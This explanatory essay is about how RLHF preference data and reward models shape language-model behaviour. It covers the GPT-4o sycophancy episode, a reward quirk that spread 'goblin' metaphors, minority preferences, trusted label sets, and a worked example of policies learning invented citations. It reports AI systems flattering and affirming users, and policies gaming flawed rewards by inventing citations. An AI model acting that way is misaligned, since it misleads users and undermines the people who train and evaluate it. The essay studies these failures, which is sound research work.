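Weighting the thumbs-up data by agreement probably wouldn't have helped, because many people seem to prefer flattery. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study in *Science* with 2,405 participants and 11 language models. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, and participants preferred the sycophantic ones. Even one sycophantic exchange made participants less willing to apologise or repair a relationship.

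In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This changes the target, but the new target may have a similar bias, because people can remain attached to a model whose answers are bad for them. When OpenAI decided to retire GPT-4o altogether in 2026, one user started crying (Schechner, 2026, *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*). OpenAI also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment and treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

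In 2026, OpenAI investigated why its models kept mentioning goblins. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the others. Training then spread the habit to other personalities.

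OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. Filtering is relatively easy when the unwanted behaviour involves a few recognisable words. Sycophancy is harder to filter because the same words of encouragement can be right for one user and wrong for another.

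### When the minority is not wrong

People can disagree about which answer is better without anyone being mistaken. Suppose 70% of people want practical help when they describe a problem and 30% want empathy. Dropping or flipping the minority labels removes the second group's preference from the data, but keeping them doesn't ensure that the policy serves that group. Under the Bradley-Terry model, practical help scores 0.85 points higher. If the policy gives both kinds of answer equally often before training and the KL coefficient is 0.1, the trained policy gives practical help about 4,800 times as often as empathy.

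A distributional reward model predicts how ratings vary between people, not just a single score. Suppose the two groups would rate three answers as follows:

| Answer | 70% group | 30% group | Average | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical help | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Empathy | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Some of both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average still gives everyone practical help. Maximising the lower rating gives everyone some of both. A policy that knows each user's group can give every user their favourite answer. Predicting the distribution makes all three possible, but the developer has to choose one.

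Related methods keep annotators' judgments separate. In jury learning, a model predicts how individual annotators would vote, and the developer chooses which of them form the jury. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also cite work in which models that preserved individual annotators' views outperformed majority votes on subjective tasks.

These methods require a record of who supplied each label. If 70% of labels favour practical help, perhaps 70% of people always prefer it, or perhaps everyone prefers it 70% of the time. Two different annotators would agree 58% of the time in either case. Only asking the same annotator the same question more than once could distinguish the two cases. Two answers from one annotator would always match in the first case, but only 58% of the time in the second. Public preference data often lacks annotator identities.

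Predicting individual preferences also remains difficult. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers, in which one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other is designed to ignore them. The best reward model tested chose the right answer 75.94% of the time in the subject area where it did best, out of three. That model didn't see the user's profile, so it presumably relied on general quality, which human raters scored slightly lower for the answers that ignored the user's needs.

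Two methods designed for personal preferences, GPO and VPL, averaged about 64% across the three areas, compared with 59% for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model based on the same language model. A third, PAL, did no better than chance. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to data with only one query per user, which may have put the methods at a disadvantage.

Preserving every view also preserves errors. If some annotators say that 17 × 3 is 41, a model that treats their mistake as a difference in values will learn to give some users wrong arithmetic. Much ordinary disagreement may come from errors, since OpenAI's researchers agreed far more often on comparisons they had discussed. Asking annotators to judge a pair again would catch many slips, but a developer has to check the facts to catch firmly held misconceptions. When the facts don't settle a disagreement, as with practical help and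 empathy, someone has to decide whose preferences count.

### The trusted set as a second proxy

Whoever chooses the trusted pairs, or the model that judges them, determines which labels count as good across the whole dataset. If the people who label the trusted set are also persuaded by confident wrong answers, the weighting will give correct training labels less weight.

Readers may misjudge answers even when they have experience and incentives. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, such readers misjudged 58.5% of the answers from one of the trained policies. A trusted set labelled under those conditions would contain more wrong labels than right ones, although the policy's flawed training may have made its answers unusually misleading.

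Optimising the weights also favours those that score well on the trusted pairs by chance. Suppose a developer tries 100 sets of weights that all produce reward models with a true accuracy of 70%. On 250 trusted pairs, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.9 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured accuracy will be about 77%, compared with 72% on 3,000 trusted pairs. Gradient methods can overfit in the same way, as they did in the Arena experiments.

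Even so, a small trusted set has a practical advantage over a large noisy one, because people can inspect it. At 20 minutes per pair, reviewing 250 pairs takes about 83 hours, while reviewing 150,000 would take 50,000 hours. Critics can point out pairs they think are wrong, and the developer can correct them and recalculate the weights without relabelling the rest. After the GPT-4o update, for example, a developer could have added pairs in which an honest answer is preferred to a flattering one.

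Adding new trusted pairs works only for problems that someone has noticed. It works best when the reviewers differ in background and expertise, since reviewers who share a blind spot may approve the same wrong labels. If the training data contain no pairs of the relevant kind, adding trusted pairs does not help, because there are no such examples to weight more heavily.

### Answers that nobody has labelled

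Policy training makes such omissions more likely to matter because it changes which answers are common. Suppose one in a thousand of the starting policy's answers contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores those answers 1 point higher than all the others. Among 1,000 pairs of the starting policy's answers, only about two compare an answer with an invented citation to one without. Giving those two pairs more weight would make the reward model depend heavily on two labels, either of which could be wrong.

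After training with a KL coefficient of 0.2, 13% of the policy's answers contain an invented citation. In 1,000 new pairs, about 225 now compare an answer that has an invented citation with one that doesn't. If annotators notice the invented citation 80% of the time, about 180 labels will favour the answer without it, which is enough to correct the reward model's mistake.

New labels are also less informative if developers collect them too late. With a coefficient of 0.1, the policy invents citations in 96% of its answers, so most new pairs compare two answers with the same fault, and only about 83 in 1,000 are informative. Developers can avoid this by collecting labels before the policy has moved too far, or by comparing its new answers with older ones.

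Lambert says labels on answers from the current model, or a closely related one, are particularly important for RLHF, though the need for them isn't well documented. Llama 2 and early versions of Claude went through several rounds of training, and Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The rounds are hard to coordinate because vendors schedule their workers weeks ahead, and data may become stale if the developer can't use it promptly.

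Fresh labels add comparisons that the old data lacked, but annotators can still have the old biases. If 70% of them prefer answers with invented citations because the citations look authoritative, the 225 new comparisons will reinforce the reward model's mistake. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from people using ChatGPT, so they probably covered recent answers well, but OpenAI believes they helped make the model more sycophantic.
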